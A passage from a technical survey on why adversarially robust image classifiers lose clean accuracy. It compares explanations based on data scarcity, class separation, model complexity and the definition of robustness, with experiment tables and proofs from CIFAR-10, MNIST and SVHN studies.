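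Raghunathan and colleagues supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from. All the networks in the table are WideResNet-28-10 models. The attack is a 20-step search with a budget of 8/255 and is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | 95.2% | 0.8% |
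| PGD adversarial training | no | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | no | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training raised both accuracies for both methods, which is good evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the loss. But some loss remained, although the theorem predicts that it should disappear. The fair baseline is the standard network that also used the unlabelled images, which scored 96.4%. Compared with that network, the PGD version loses 4.6 points and the TRADES version 6.7. When neither network has the extra images, the losses are 7.9 and 11.2 points, so the images removed about 40% of the loss for each method.

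The accuracy loss that remains on CIFAR-10 could come from too little data or from something else. The theorem assumes unlimited unlabelled data, a linear model and a true function whose output no permitted attack can change. Half a million images may be too few, and a deep network does not simply choose the smallest weights that fit the data.

The loss on the unlabelled images needs both a term for correct predictions and a term for stable ones. A method that used only the stability term on these images scored 83.2% on natural images, lower than every other method in the table. Standard self-training used only the correctness term and produced a network with no robustness.

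The team also tested a smaller network against an attacker who may rotate and shift images. Robust training against the worst of ten random changes slightly raised clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, so there was no trade-off for this kind of attack. Robust self-training raised clean accuracy further, to 95.8%.

### Two experiments on training-set size

If a shortage of examples causes the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should shrink as the training set grows. Two teams tested this, and their results seemed opposite at first.

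Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less so on the other two. The benefit shrank as they added examples, and eventually the robust networks became less accurate on clean images than the standard ones. They attributed the early benefit to the usual effect of data augmentation, in which altered copies of the training images stop a network from memorising too much. They attributed the later loss to the conflict between robust and non-robust features, which more data can't remove.

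Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10 subsets ranging from 1,250 to the full 50,000 images, with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The robust networks made more mistakes on natural images than standard ones, but the gap shrank as the training set grew. The team extrapolated this trend and concluded that enough data should eliminate the trade-off.

On CIFAR-10 the two results are consistent, because they describe the accuracy gap at different dataset sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that with 100 images, a five-hundredth of the data, the robust network could be slightly more accurate than the standard one. As the dataset grows, then, the robust network seems to start out about as accurate as the standard one or slightly more so, fall behind, and later narrow the gap. Tsipras and colleagues stress the stage where it falls behind, and Raghunathan and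 colleagues stress the later narrowing.

The teams disagree about what happens beyond 50,000 images, and neither experiment can settle that. The narrowing gap could level off above zero. In the experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 still lost 2.6 percentage points with a budget of 2/255 and 5.7 points with 4/255. Measuring the gap in percentage points also makes it look more likely that extra data will close it. Both error rates fall as data grow, so the gap would shrink even if the robust network kept making, say, one and a half times as many mistakes as the standard one. Robust networks trained on millions of generated images are a better test of the extrapolation than any subset of CIFAR-10.

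On MNIST, the results conflict. With the full dataset and a perturbation budget of 0.3 (pixel values range from 0 to 1), Tsipras and colleagues measured 97.37% clean accuracy after adversarial training and 99.31% after standard training. Raghunathan and colleagues used the same budget and found no loss of clean accuracy. Their robust network was more accurate than the standard one when trained on few examples, and both reached the same low error with the full dataset.

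They traced the difference to the random weights from which training starts. With better starting weights, adversarial training converged faster and lost no clean accuracy at the same level of robustness, while standard training was just as accurate either way. If they are right, the loss on MNIST came from incomplete training rather than a shortage of examples, and it is not evidence of a conflict in the task.

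### Settings in which more data hurts

Some theoretical results count against this view. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) cites an earlier proof by Lin Chen and colleagues that more training data can widen the gap in error between robust and standard models. The gap can widen even while both models improve, if the standard model improves faster. The proof is also consistent with the CIFAR-10 curve, on which the gap widens before it narrows.

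Min and colleagues make the stronger claim that more data can reduce a robust model's accuracy on natural inputs. Their clearest example has $N$ columns, each containing one positive point slightly above a horizontal line and one negative point the same distance below it. A classifier sets a threshold in each column and calls everything above it positive. If it has no training data from a column, it leaves that threshold on the line, which happens to be correct.

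Suppose the attacker can move points further than the distance between the two classes. When a training example is positive, robust training lowers the threshold in its column far enough to protect the point from any attack. This puts the threshold below the column's negative point, so the classifier gets that point wrong. The classifier therefore misclassifies one of the two points in each column that appears in the training data. With ten columns, the expected error on natural inputs is 5% after one training example and 33% after ten, and it approaches 50% as the training set grows.

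The proof is valid but has little bearing on photographs. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that its attacker is strong enough to change the correct label, which the limits on changes to images are meant to prevent. If the largest change the attacker can make is smaller than the distance between the classes, the classifier makes no errors on natural inputs, whatever the size of the training set.

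Min and colleagues also studied a Gaussian task like the one above, with weights limited to the range from $-W$ to $W$. They describe three cases. More data always helps against a weak attacker and eventually hurts against a strong one. Against an attacker slightly weaker than the features, the error falls, rises and then falls again as data is added. This middle case would be the most relevant to images, but its proof uses a faulty formula for the robust classifier. If a feature's average in the training data is positive but smaller than ε, the formula gives it a weight of $-W$. For example, if the average is 0.5, ε is 0.75 and $W = 1$, the worst-case score is −1.25 with a weight of −1, −0.25 with a weight of +1, and 0 with a weight of 0, so robust training would give the feature a weight of 0.

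With the correct weights, more data always helps when ε is smaller than the features' averages, and the middle case disappears from this model. Against a stronger attacker, more data still eventually hurts, because the classifier learns to ignore every feature.

The simulations with other losses do not depend on the formula, and some of them show the effect. With a single feature that averages +1 or −1 and has noise of standard deviation 1, the error rate rose and then fell as training data was added, for budgets between 0.7 and 1.0. In a support vector machine with two such features, more data raised the test loss at a budget of 0.7. The classes in these tasks overlap so much that even the best possible classifier for two features mislabels about 8% of natural inputs, and the attacker can easily move many inputs across the boundary. Classes in common image datasets are much further apart,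 so these simulations are weak evidence about photographs.

The kind of data may matter as well as the amount. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which some training examples are hard because their signal is weaker than the attacker's budget. In this model, adding more hard examples makes an adversarially trained classifier more accurate on natural hard inputs but less accurate on the same inputs under attack. A larger dataset with many such examples could therefore raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy.

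In some tasks, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for a family of tasks with normally distributed classes, adversarial training leaves a fixed loss of clean accuracy however many examples it uses, except in one special case. The best robust classifier weights the features differently from the best standard one, as in the 52-feature model of Hu and colleagues. A shortage of examples can explain the whole loss of clean accuracy on photographs only if their classes are far enough apart for one classifier to achieve both the best clean accuracy and the best robustness.

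## The view that models and training methods cause the conflict

If the classes in a dataset are far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on it. If photographs are like this, robustness does not require any loss of clean accuracy, and the conflict arises because present models and training methods do not produce such a classifier. Yang and colleagues, who made this argument in 2020, measured the distances between images in four datasets, proved that wide enough gaps guarantee such a classifier, and then looked for what goes wrong in training.

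### Distances between images of different classes

For every training image, Yang and colleagues searched the training set for the closest image with a different label. They then did the same for every test image, again searching the training set. They measured distance in the ℓ∞ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances they found:

| Dataset | Training image to training image | Test image to training image | Budget ε | Twice the budget |
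|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can make two images identical only if none of their pixel values differ by more than 2ε. On CIFAR-10 that limit is 16 steps out of 255, and the closest pair of images from different classes is 54 steps apart. SVHN has the narrowest margin, with its closest pair 24 steps apart against the same limit of 16. MNIST images from different classes would be more than 2ε apart even at the ε of 0.3 that other teams have used.

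These figures exclude three of SVHN's 73,257 training images: both copies of a picture labeled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and one very noisy example. They also exclude three Restricted ImageNet pictures that appear twice, labeled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other noisy images. No classifier can be right about both copies of a picture with conflicting labels, but there are too few such pictures to explain a loss of several percentage points.

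### Proof that a robust and accurate classifier exists

The proof uses two definitions. Data are r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. The CIFAR-10 images have r = 0.106, more than three times the budget. A function $f$ is L-locally Lipschitz around an input $x$ if, for every $x'$ within distance $r$ of $x$,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot \mathrm{dist}(x, x').$$

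In other words, near $x$ the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of distance.

Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all inputs that can occur with label $i$. Yang and colleagues give each label a score, which is the distance from the input to the closest member of that set, divided by $r$. The classifier $g$ picks the label with the lowest score:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f_i(x)$$

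1. A natural input with label $y$ belongs to $\mathcal{X}^{(y)}$, so its score for $y$ is 0. Every other class is at least $2r$ away, so every other score is at least 2.
2. By the triangle inequality, moving an input by a distance $t$ changes its distance to any set by at most $t$. Each score therefore changes by at most $t/r$, which makes $f$ locally Lipschitz with $L = 1/r$.
3. If the attacker moves the input by less than $r$, the score for $y$ stays below 1 and every other score stays above 1. The classifier still answers $y$.

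If the measured CIFAR-10 distances held for all possible images, an image altered by an attack of size 0.031 would still be within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from every other class. The classifier resembles a nearest-neighbour search, but it requires every image that could occur in each class, and nobody has that set. The theorem therefore establishes that the classifier exists but does not provide a way to build it.

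### Separation in a sample and in the distribution

The theorem requires gaps in the whole distribution of images, but Yang and colleagues could only measure gaps in a sample. With 3,072 values per image, sampled images are far apart whether or not the classes overlap. For example, in a sample of 50,000 points from the task Tsipras and colleagues invented, with the figures used earlier, the closest pair with different labels would typically differ by about 4 in at least one feature, far more than 2ε (0.12). The sample would look very well separated even though the task forces a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

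A control experiment by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They repeated the measurements after giving the images random labels. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images with different labels fell to 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, both still above 2ε. By the same theorem, some function fits the randomly labelled training images perfectly and robustly, but no method can predict the random label of a new image. The average distance to the nearest image with a different label hardly changed, at 0.479 with the true labels and about 0.475 with random ones. Yang and colleagues stress the fall in the minimum, which does indicate that the closest pairs usually share a label.

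They accept that their measurements don't prove perfect accuracy and robustness for the whole distribution. They reply that if images close to another class were common, some would have turned up in the test sets, and none did. This only rules out closeness to the training images, and a test image could still be close to a possible image outside both sets. The earlier argument from human vision better supports the separation, but it works only for clear photographs, not for blurry ones that people disagree about how to label.

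Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images, to check that ordinary designs can represent a robust and accurate classifier. The CIFAR-10 network scored 100.00% on natural test images and 99.99% under attack, and the SVHN and MNIST networks did almost as well. These scores show that a network can fit tens of thousands of known images robustly, but they don't measure performance on new images, which is harder to achieve.

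### The smallest possible robust error

A more informative measure than the closest pair is the number of close pairs. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used it to compute the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a given set of images from two classes:

1. Take equally many images from each class and measure the distance between every pair with different labels.
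2. Mark a pair as confusable if the two images are at most 2ε apart.
3. Match images across the classes, using each image once, so that as many matched pairs as possible are confusable.

An attacker can turn both images in a confusable pair into the same picture, and any classifier then gets one of them wrong. If the matching pairs up 10% of each class in this way, no classifier can have a robust error below 5%. In general,

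$$\min_g \mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(g) = \frac{1-C}{2},$$

where $C$ is the share of matched pairs that are not confusable. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here a move between confusable images is free and any other move costs 1, so $C$ is the lowest average cost. In the striped interval, every point has a confusable partner, so $C$ is 0 and the formula gives the same 50% as before. If the minimum is 0, some classifier has no robust error, and it has no natural error either.

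Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They concentrated on ℓ2 budgets because the classes were so far apart under ℓ∞ budgets that the lower bounds on robust error were uninformative. Adversarially trained networks had higher robust error than the computed minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, most of all on CIFAR-10. There, adversarial training no longer converged at ℓ2 budgets above 1.5, three times the usual budget.

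Yang and colleagues cite these bounds, which are zero at the usual budgets, to support their conclusion. But the bounds have the same weakness as the distance measurements. A larger sample would contain closer pairs, so the true minimum error could be higher than the one computed from 4,000 images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the method from counts of errors to losses such as cross-entropy.

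### Accuracy on training images and on new ones

Yang and colleagues tested two possible reasons why training misses a good classifier: the network's output may change too steeply around each image, or what the network learns may not carry over to new images. They measured steepness as the largest change in output per unit of ℓ∞ change within the budget, averaged over the test images. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD:

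| Training method | Clean, training images | Clean, test images | Robust, test images | Steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.00% | 93.81% | 0.00% | 426 |
| PGD adversarial training | 99.84% | 83.51% | 43.51% | 26 |
| TRADES, high weight on robustness | 98.93% | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13 |

Adversarial training made the network's output far less steep. It also lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points on test images but by only 0.16 points on training images. Under attack, the same network correctly classified about 93% of the training images and less than half of the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network therefore fit the natural training images almost as well with robust training as without it, and nearly all the extra errors were on images it had not trained on.

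This finding doesn't show whether the conflict comes from training methods or from too few examples. A network that fits 50,000 images and fails on others may need a better method, more images or both. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training lowered test accuracy by a smaller amount, 3.1 points, and unlike in the earlier result, about half of that drop was already present on the training images.

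The team then added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off a random share of a network's internal values at each training step. The version of robust self-training in this table used no unlabelled images:

| Dataset and method | Clean, no dropout | Clean, dropout | Robust, no dropout | Robust, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, standard | 95.85% | 96.66% | 2.66% | 1.52% |
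| SVHN, robust self-training | 92.39% | 95.19% | 51.39% | 55.22% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.85% | 94.10% | 54.37% | 62.41% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.51% | 85.20% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.55% | 86.43% | 46.63% | 49.01% |

On SVHN, dropout raised both clean and adversarial accuracy for both robust methods. It also cut the gap in clean accuracy between robust self-training and the standard network from 3.5 points to 1.5, even though the standard network improved too. Since the data stayed the same, this is good evidence that part of the gap came from how the networks were trained. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was smaller, and the TRADES network with dropout was still 7.4 points behind the standard one. Later networks have done somewhat better, but the average gap in Bunzel's comparison of identical designs is still 7.9 points.

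Poor generalisation can't be the whole explanation either. With dropout, the SVHN network trained with TRADES was only 0.48 points more accurate on training images than on test images, so almost no overfitting remained. It was still 2.6 points less accurate than the standard network on natural test images. Its accuracy on training images was 94.6%, which was lower than the standard network's accuracy on test images.

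### An experiment with inserted pixels

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the link between accuracy and steepness by raising clean accuracy and looking for a loss of robustness. They inserted rows and columns of constant-valued pixels between the pixels of every CIFAR-10 image and trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%, and accuracy under AutoAttack, which could also change the inserted pixels, fell from 0.01% to 0.00%. Bai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but the original network already had almost no robustness.

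Bai and colleagues also reset the inserted pixels to their constant value after each attack, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 86.25%. They concluded that the network was vulnerable almost entirely through the inserted pixels. However, the attack did not account for the reset, so it wasted much of its budget on changes that the reset undid. An attacker who knew about the reset would change only the original pixels. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not present the reset as a defence.

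Their other results suggest that such an attacker would succeed. In one variant, they doubled the height and width of each image, which matched the spacing at which the network's first layer samples its input. Accuracy under AutoAttack after the reset was 0.00%, so changing only the original pixels was enough to make the network misclassify every image.

Clean accuracy may have risen because the larger image gives the first layer of this ResNet-18 more positions to sample. That layer skips every second position, which discards a lot of detail from a 32-by-32 image. The standard ResNet-18 in the slides by Waseda and colleagues reached 94.17% without inserted pixels. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that accuracy causes vulnerability.

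### Tasks that need a complex classifier

Yang and colleagues' MNIST results suggest that network size is another cause. They trained a small network and a larger one with a budget of 0.1. TRADES with a high weight on robustness lowered the small network's clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%. The larger network scored 99.59% with the same training and 99.51% with standard training. Its robust accuracy was also five points higher than the small network's.

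In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran proved that a trade-off can arise in this way. In the majority-vote task described earlier, each feature matches the label with probability 0.51. A simple classifier can choose only how many features to count. With a budget of 0.5, the choice has these consequences:

| Features counted | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
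| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 20.0% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | about 0% |
| 10,001, rounded before the vote | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Each extra feature adds a little information and gives the attacker one more value to shift. Under attack, a vote is safe only if more than three quarters of its features are right, which becomes very unlikely as their number grows. Nakkiran proved that for every such vote without rounding,

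$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} + (\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}})^{\gamma} \ge 1,$$

where γ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the number of features. Anyone who studied only these votes would see a trade-off and might blame the task, but rounding removes it.

Rounding is a small addition, so Nakkiran built another task in which robustness takes far more computation. The input is a string $z$ of zeros and ones, and the label is $g(z)$, where $g$ is a function that no fast program can predict noticeably better than guessing. The input also includes a feature equal to $\varepsilon\,g(z)$, as if each photograph had a faint code for its label in one corner. A standard classifier reads the code and is always right. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can rewrite the code, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from $z$, which takes time that grows exponentially with the length of $z$. Nakkiran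 admits that such functions are unlikely in nature and suggests thinking of $g$ as merely too hard for networks of a given size.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, used a similar idea to object to the conclusion Yang and colleagues drew from separation. In their task, all features but one place the input on a grid point, and each grid point has an arbitrary label. The last feature is slightly above one half for one label and slightly below it for the other, so a linear classifier can classify every input correctly using only that feature. Because an attacker can mask this small difference, a robust classifier has to encode the label of nearly every grid point.

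The grid points are far apart, so the data are r-separated and a perfect robust classifier exists. A grid with as many features as a CIFAR-10 image and the separation measured in CIFAR-10 has about 10^1,849 points. But for the hardest labellings, a network needs about 10^345 weights, up to a constant factor, to bring robust error below a fixed level, according to the theorem by Li and colleagues. Fitting $N$ training examples of $d$ features robustly takes only about $N \times d$ weights. This difference could explain why robust networks do so much better on training images than on new ones.

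The labels of photographs are not arbitrary. A cat moved slightly to the left is still a cat, and a network can use such regularities instead of storing a label for every image. Photographs also fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Li and colleagues cite work that describes MNIST digits with about 10 numbers instead of 784, and they prove that the necessary network size then grows exponentially with the smaller number. Their proof covers only attacks that keep the image within that small part of the space, but adversarial noise usually takes it outside.

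Training may be unable to find a robust classifier even if one of moderate size exists. Nakkiran cites a task by Bubeck and colleagues in which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm can learn one, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. Nobody has proved that the same is true of photographs, but the example means that the existence of a robust classifier does not guarantee that a better training method will find it.

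### How far robustness moves the best boundary

A limit on complexity causes no loss if the classifier can be as complex as necessary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, studied this case for two classes. They considered every possible classifier and compared the one with the lowest robust error at budget ε to the Bayes classifier. For budgets of at most 1, the distance between the two is at most

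$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ if the Bayes boundary has corners,} \qquad C\,\varepsilon \ \text{ if it is smooth,}$$

where $C$ does not depend on ε. An earlier result by two of the three had the rate $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ for $d$ features. For a CIFAR image and a budget of 8/255 that expression is 0.999, compared with 0.18 for $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

Morris and colleagues call this distance geometric accuracy. Each classifier divides the space of inputs into two regions, one per label. Geometric accuracy is the largest distance, within a bounded area, from a point in one classifier's region to the other classifier's region for the same label. It measures distance between inputs rather than the share of images misclassified.

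Shifting the decision boundary slightly usually lowers clean accuracy very little, because both labels are almost equally likely near the boundary. Suppose a single feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1, and the positive class is three times as common. The best standard classifier puts its threshold at −0.549 and has a natural error of 12.70%. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the best robust classifier puts its threshold at −0.610 and has a natural error of 12.73%. With a budget of 0.2, the threshold is −0.687 and the natural error is 12.86%.

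Morris and colleagues' theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the space and that the advantage of the more likely label grows steadily with distance from the boundary. These assumptions make the Bayes classifier unique. Data that are r-separated violate the first assumption because they leave an empty gap between classes, and any boundary inside that gap is equally accurate on natural inputs. The theorem therefore covers overlapping classes, while Yang and colleagues' theorem covers separated ones. Morris and colleagues' result is also compatible with the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved, since one feature in the latter's task takes only two values and the attacker's budget there does not shrink towards zero.

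The bound may be too loose to be useful for images at the usual perturbation budgets. With a smooth boundary, the constant $C$ grows in proportion to the number of features. A CIFAR image has 3,072 features, and multiplying that by a budget of 8/255 gives about 96, while no two images can be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Unless the rest of the constant is very small, the bound does not restrict where the robust boundary can be.

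Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets. It requires roughly $\varepsilon^{-Kd}$ examples, where $K$ is between 3/2 and 3. With $d$ = 3,072 features and a budget of $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, even the lower value of $K$ gives about 10^6,900 examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Ten features would still require more than 10^22. The theorem proves only that this many examples are enough, so robust training could succeed with far fewer, but it gives no guarantee for any image dataset that anyone could collect.

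## The view that the definition of robustness causes the conflict

A classifier counts as robust on an image only if it gives the original label everywhere within the perturbation budget. If the correct label changes somewhere within that budget, the classifier has to be wrong there to count as robust. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) argues that this flaw in the definition creates the apparent conflict with accuracy.

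The proposed definition uses a reference labeller, such as a person. A change to an input counts as a successful attack only if it makes a previously correct classifier wrong while the reference labeller still gives the original label. In the striped interval, the classifier that labels every point correctly therefore has no adversarial error, because moving a point into the next stripe also changes its correct label. More generally, if the reference labeller is the Bayes classifier, a copy of it has the lowest possible natural error and no adversarial error, so there is no trade-off. The trade-off returns if the reference labeller is not a Bayes classifier, because no classifier can then match both the reference labeller and a Bayes classifier.

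The new definition makes no difference when no permitted change to an image alters its correct label. Suggala and colleagues proved that the usual definition causes no conflict in that case, which agrees with the theorem of Yang and colleagues on separated classes. If photographs meet this condition, another part of the training target must cause the conflict.

### Constant predictions and label-following predictions

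Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, located the fault in the probabilities that a network assigns to the labels. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ for input $x$. It might be 70% "cat" for a blurry picture that people disagree about. Let $p_\theta(y|x)$ be the network's prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction $Q$ is from a true distribution $P$:

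$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Written with this measure, the target of ordinary adversarial training is

$$R_{\text{usual}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big],$$

where $B(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker can reach from $x$. Pang and colleagues changed one symbol to get the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

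$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

The usual target compares the prediction at the altered input $x'$ with the true probabilities at the original input $x$, so the prediction should stay the same throughout the ball around $x$. SCORE instead uses the true probabilities at $x'$, so the prediction should change wherever those probabilities do.

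SCORE can't be negative, and it is zero when the network predicts the true probabilities at every reachable input. Those predictions also minimise the standard risk, so one model is optimal for both goals, and picking its most probable label gives the Bayes classifier. Under the usual target, a model that predicts the true probabilities has a positive error whenever they vary within a ball, and a different model may have a lower error.

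### A one-dimensional example

Suppose inputs $x$ are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the attacker can move each one by up to 1, and the true probability of the positive label is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. This probability rises from 12% at −1 to 50% at 0 and 88% at 1.

At 0.5 the true probability is 73.1%, which is the prediction SCORE rewards. Under the usual target, the most damaging change moves every input above 0 one unit to the left and every input below 0 one unit to the right. The inputs at 1.5 and −0.5 therefore both end up at 0.5, but the target prediction is 95.3% for the first and 26.9% for the second. Predicting the average of the two, 61.1%, minimizes their combined loss at 0.56, compared with 0.63 for predicting the true probability.

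| Input | True probability (best under SCORE) | Best prediction under the usual target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 55.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 61.1% |
| 0.75 | 81.8% | 67.4% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 74.1% |

The usual target favors predictions that are too cautious near the boundary. But both columns are above 50% for every input above 0 and below 50% for every input below 0, so the two models give the same labels and have the same clean accuracy. Caution lowers accuracy only if it also moves the boundary. That can happen when one class is more common, but in the earlier example with a three-to-one imbalance, the shift barely raised natural error. SCORE removes a real inconsistency, but experiments are needed to determine whether that inconsistency explains a loss of several percentage points on photographs.

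### Training without the true probabilities

Nobody knows the true label probabilities of photographs, let alone how they change from pixel to pixel, so a program can't minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues got around this by replacing the KL divergence with a distance $D$ that obeys the triangle inequality. Then

$$\big|R^{D}_{\text{usual}} - C\big| \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{SCORE}} \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{usual}} + C,$$

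where $C$ is the largest change in the true probabilities within a ball, averaged over inputs. The right-hand side means that lowering the usual error also lowers a ceiling on SCORE. The left-hand side is a warning. SCORE can reach zero only if the usual error equals $C$, and pushing the usual error further down forces SCORE up again. In a small simulation with $C$ at about 0.12, SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 training steps and then rose while the usual error kept falling. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is why long adversarial training often ends in overfitting.

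For image classifiers, they kept the usual target and replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the probabilities. A version of the same bound covers this change. The results are for the TRADES method with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also trained the WideResNets on a million generated images.

| Dataset and network | Clean, KL | AutoAttack, KL | Clean, squared | AutoAttack, squared |
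|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.47% | 49.14% | 83.75% | 49.57% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97% | 60.73% | 88.10% | 61.51% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94% | 63.58% | 88.57% | 63.74% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 60.46% | 33.49% | 63.99% | 33.65% |

Clean accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.5 points, and robust accuracy rose slightly too. With a lower weight on stability, the CIFAR-100 network reached 65.56% clean accuracy but lost 0.4 points of robust accuracy.

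These gains are useful but are weak evidence for the theory behind them. The networks were still trained towards a constant prediction in each ball, so the experiments test a loss function and not SCORE itself. With squared error throughout, lowering the weight on stability from 6 to 3 also raised the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 from 86.64% to 88.60% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

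Pang and colleagues concede that a trade-off remains when data are finite, because their guarantee holds only for the whole distribution. Their most accurate WideResNet-28-10 in the comparison with earlier methods scored 88.61% on natural CIFAR-10 images, 7.4 points below the published figure for a standard network of that design.

### Excessive invariance

SCORE does not change the test of robust accuracy, because Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same throughout the ball. Other work disputes that assumption. Besides reacting to irrelevant changes, a classifier can fail by ignoring relevant ones, a failure that Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

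"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" describes an ImageNet network that can run backwards, from its internal values to the picture that produces them. The experiment combined the 1,000 class scores of one photograph with the remaining internal values of another. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the class probabilities of the first. A gradient-based attack exposed the same weakness in an ordinary ResNet-152. Neither network was trained for robustness, so robust training can't be the only source of the problem.

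Making a classifier robust to small pixel changes can make it worse at detecting changes that alter what the image shows. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier of handwritten digits that gets its robustness by first rounding every pixel to black or white. After rounding, a 1 and a 4 that any person can tell apart may become the same picture, so the classifier gives them the same label.

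Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on people. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then altered the original to look more like it, within the perturbation budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, which were mixed with unaltered ones. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

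| ℓ∞ budget (pixels from 0 to 1) | Automated changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All the classifiers in the comparison scored 99% on the untouched digits, none of which changed label, but they did badly on the digits whose label had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the changed digits from the automated attack, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. The samples are small, but in further tests agreement with people fell as the training budget grew.

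Another team proved mathematically that their network's accuracy is at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images made within that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and the label people chose 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the accuracy it guarantees is measured against the original label, which is no longer right for many of these images.

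This result also shows that the distances between dataset images cannot prove on their own that a perturbation budget is safe. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that a budget of 0.3 is safe on MNIST, yet changes of that size made people see about a fifth of the digits as something else. This can happen because people recognise many digits that are not in the dataset, and some of those lie between the dataset images.

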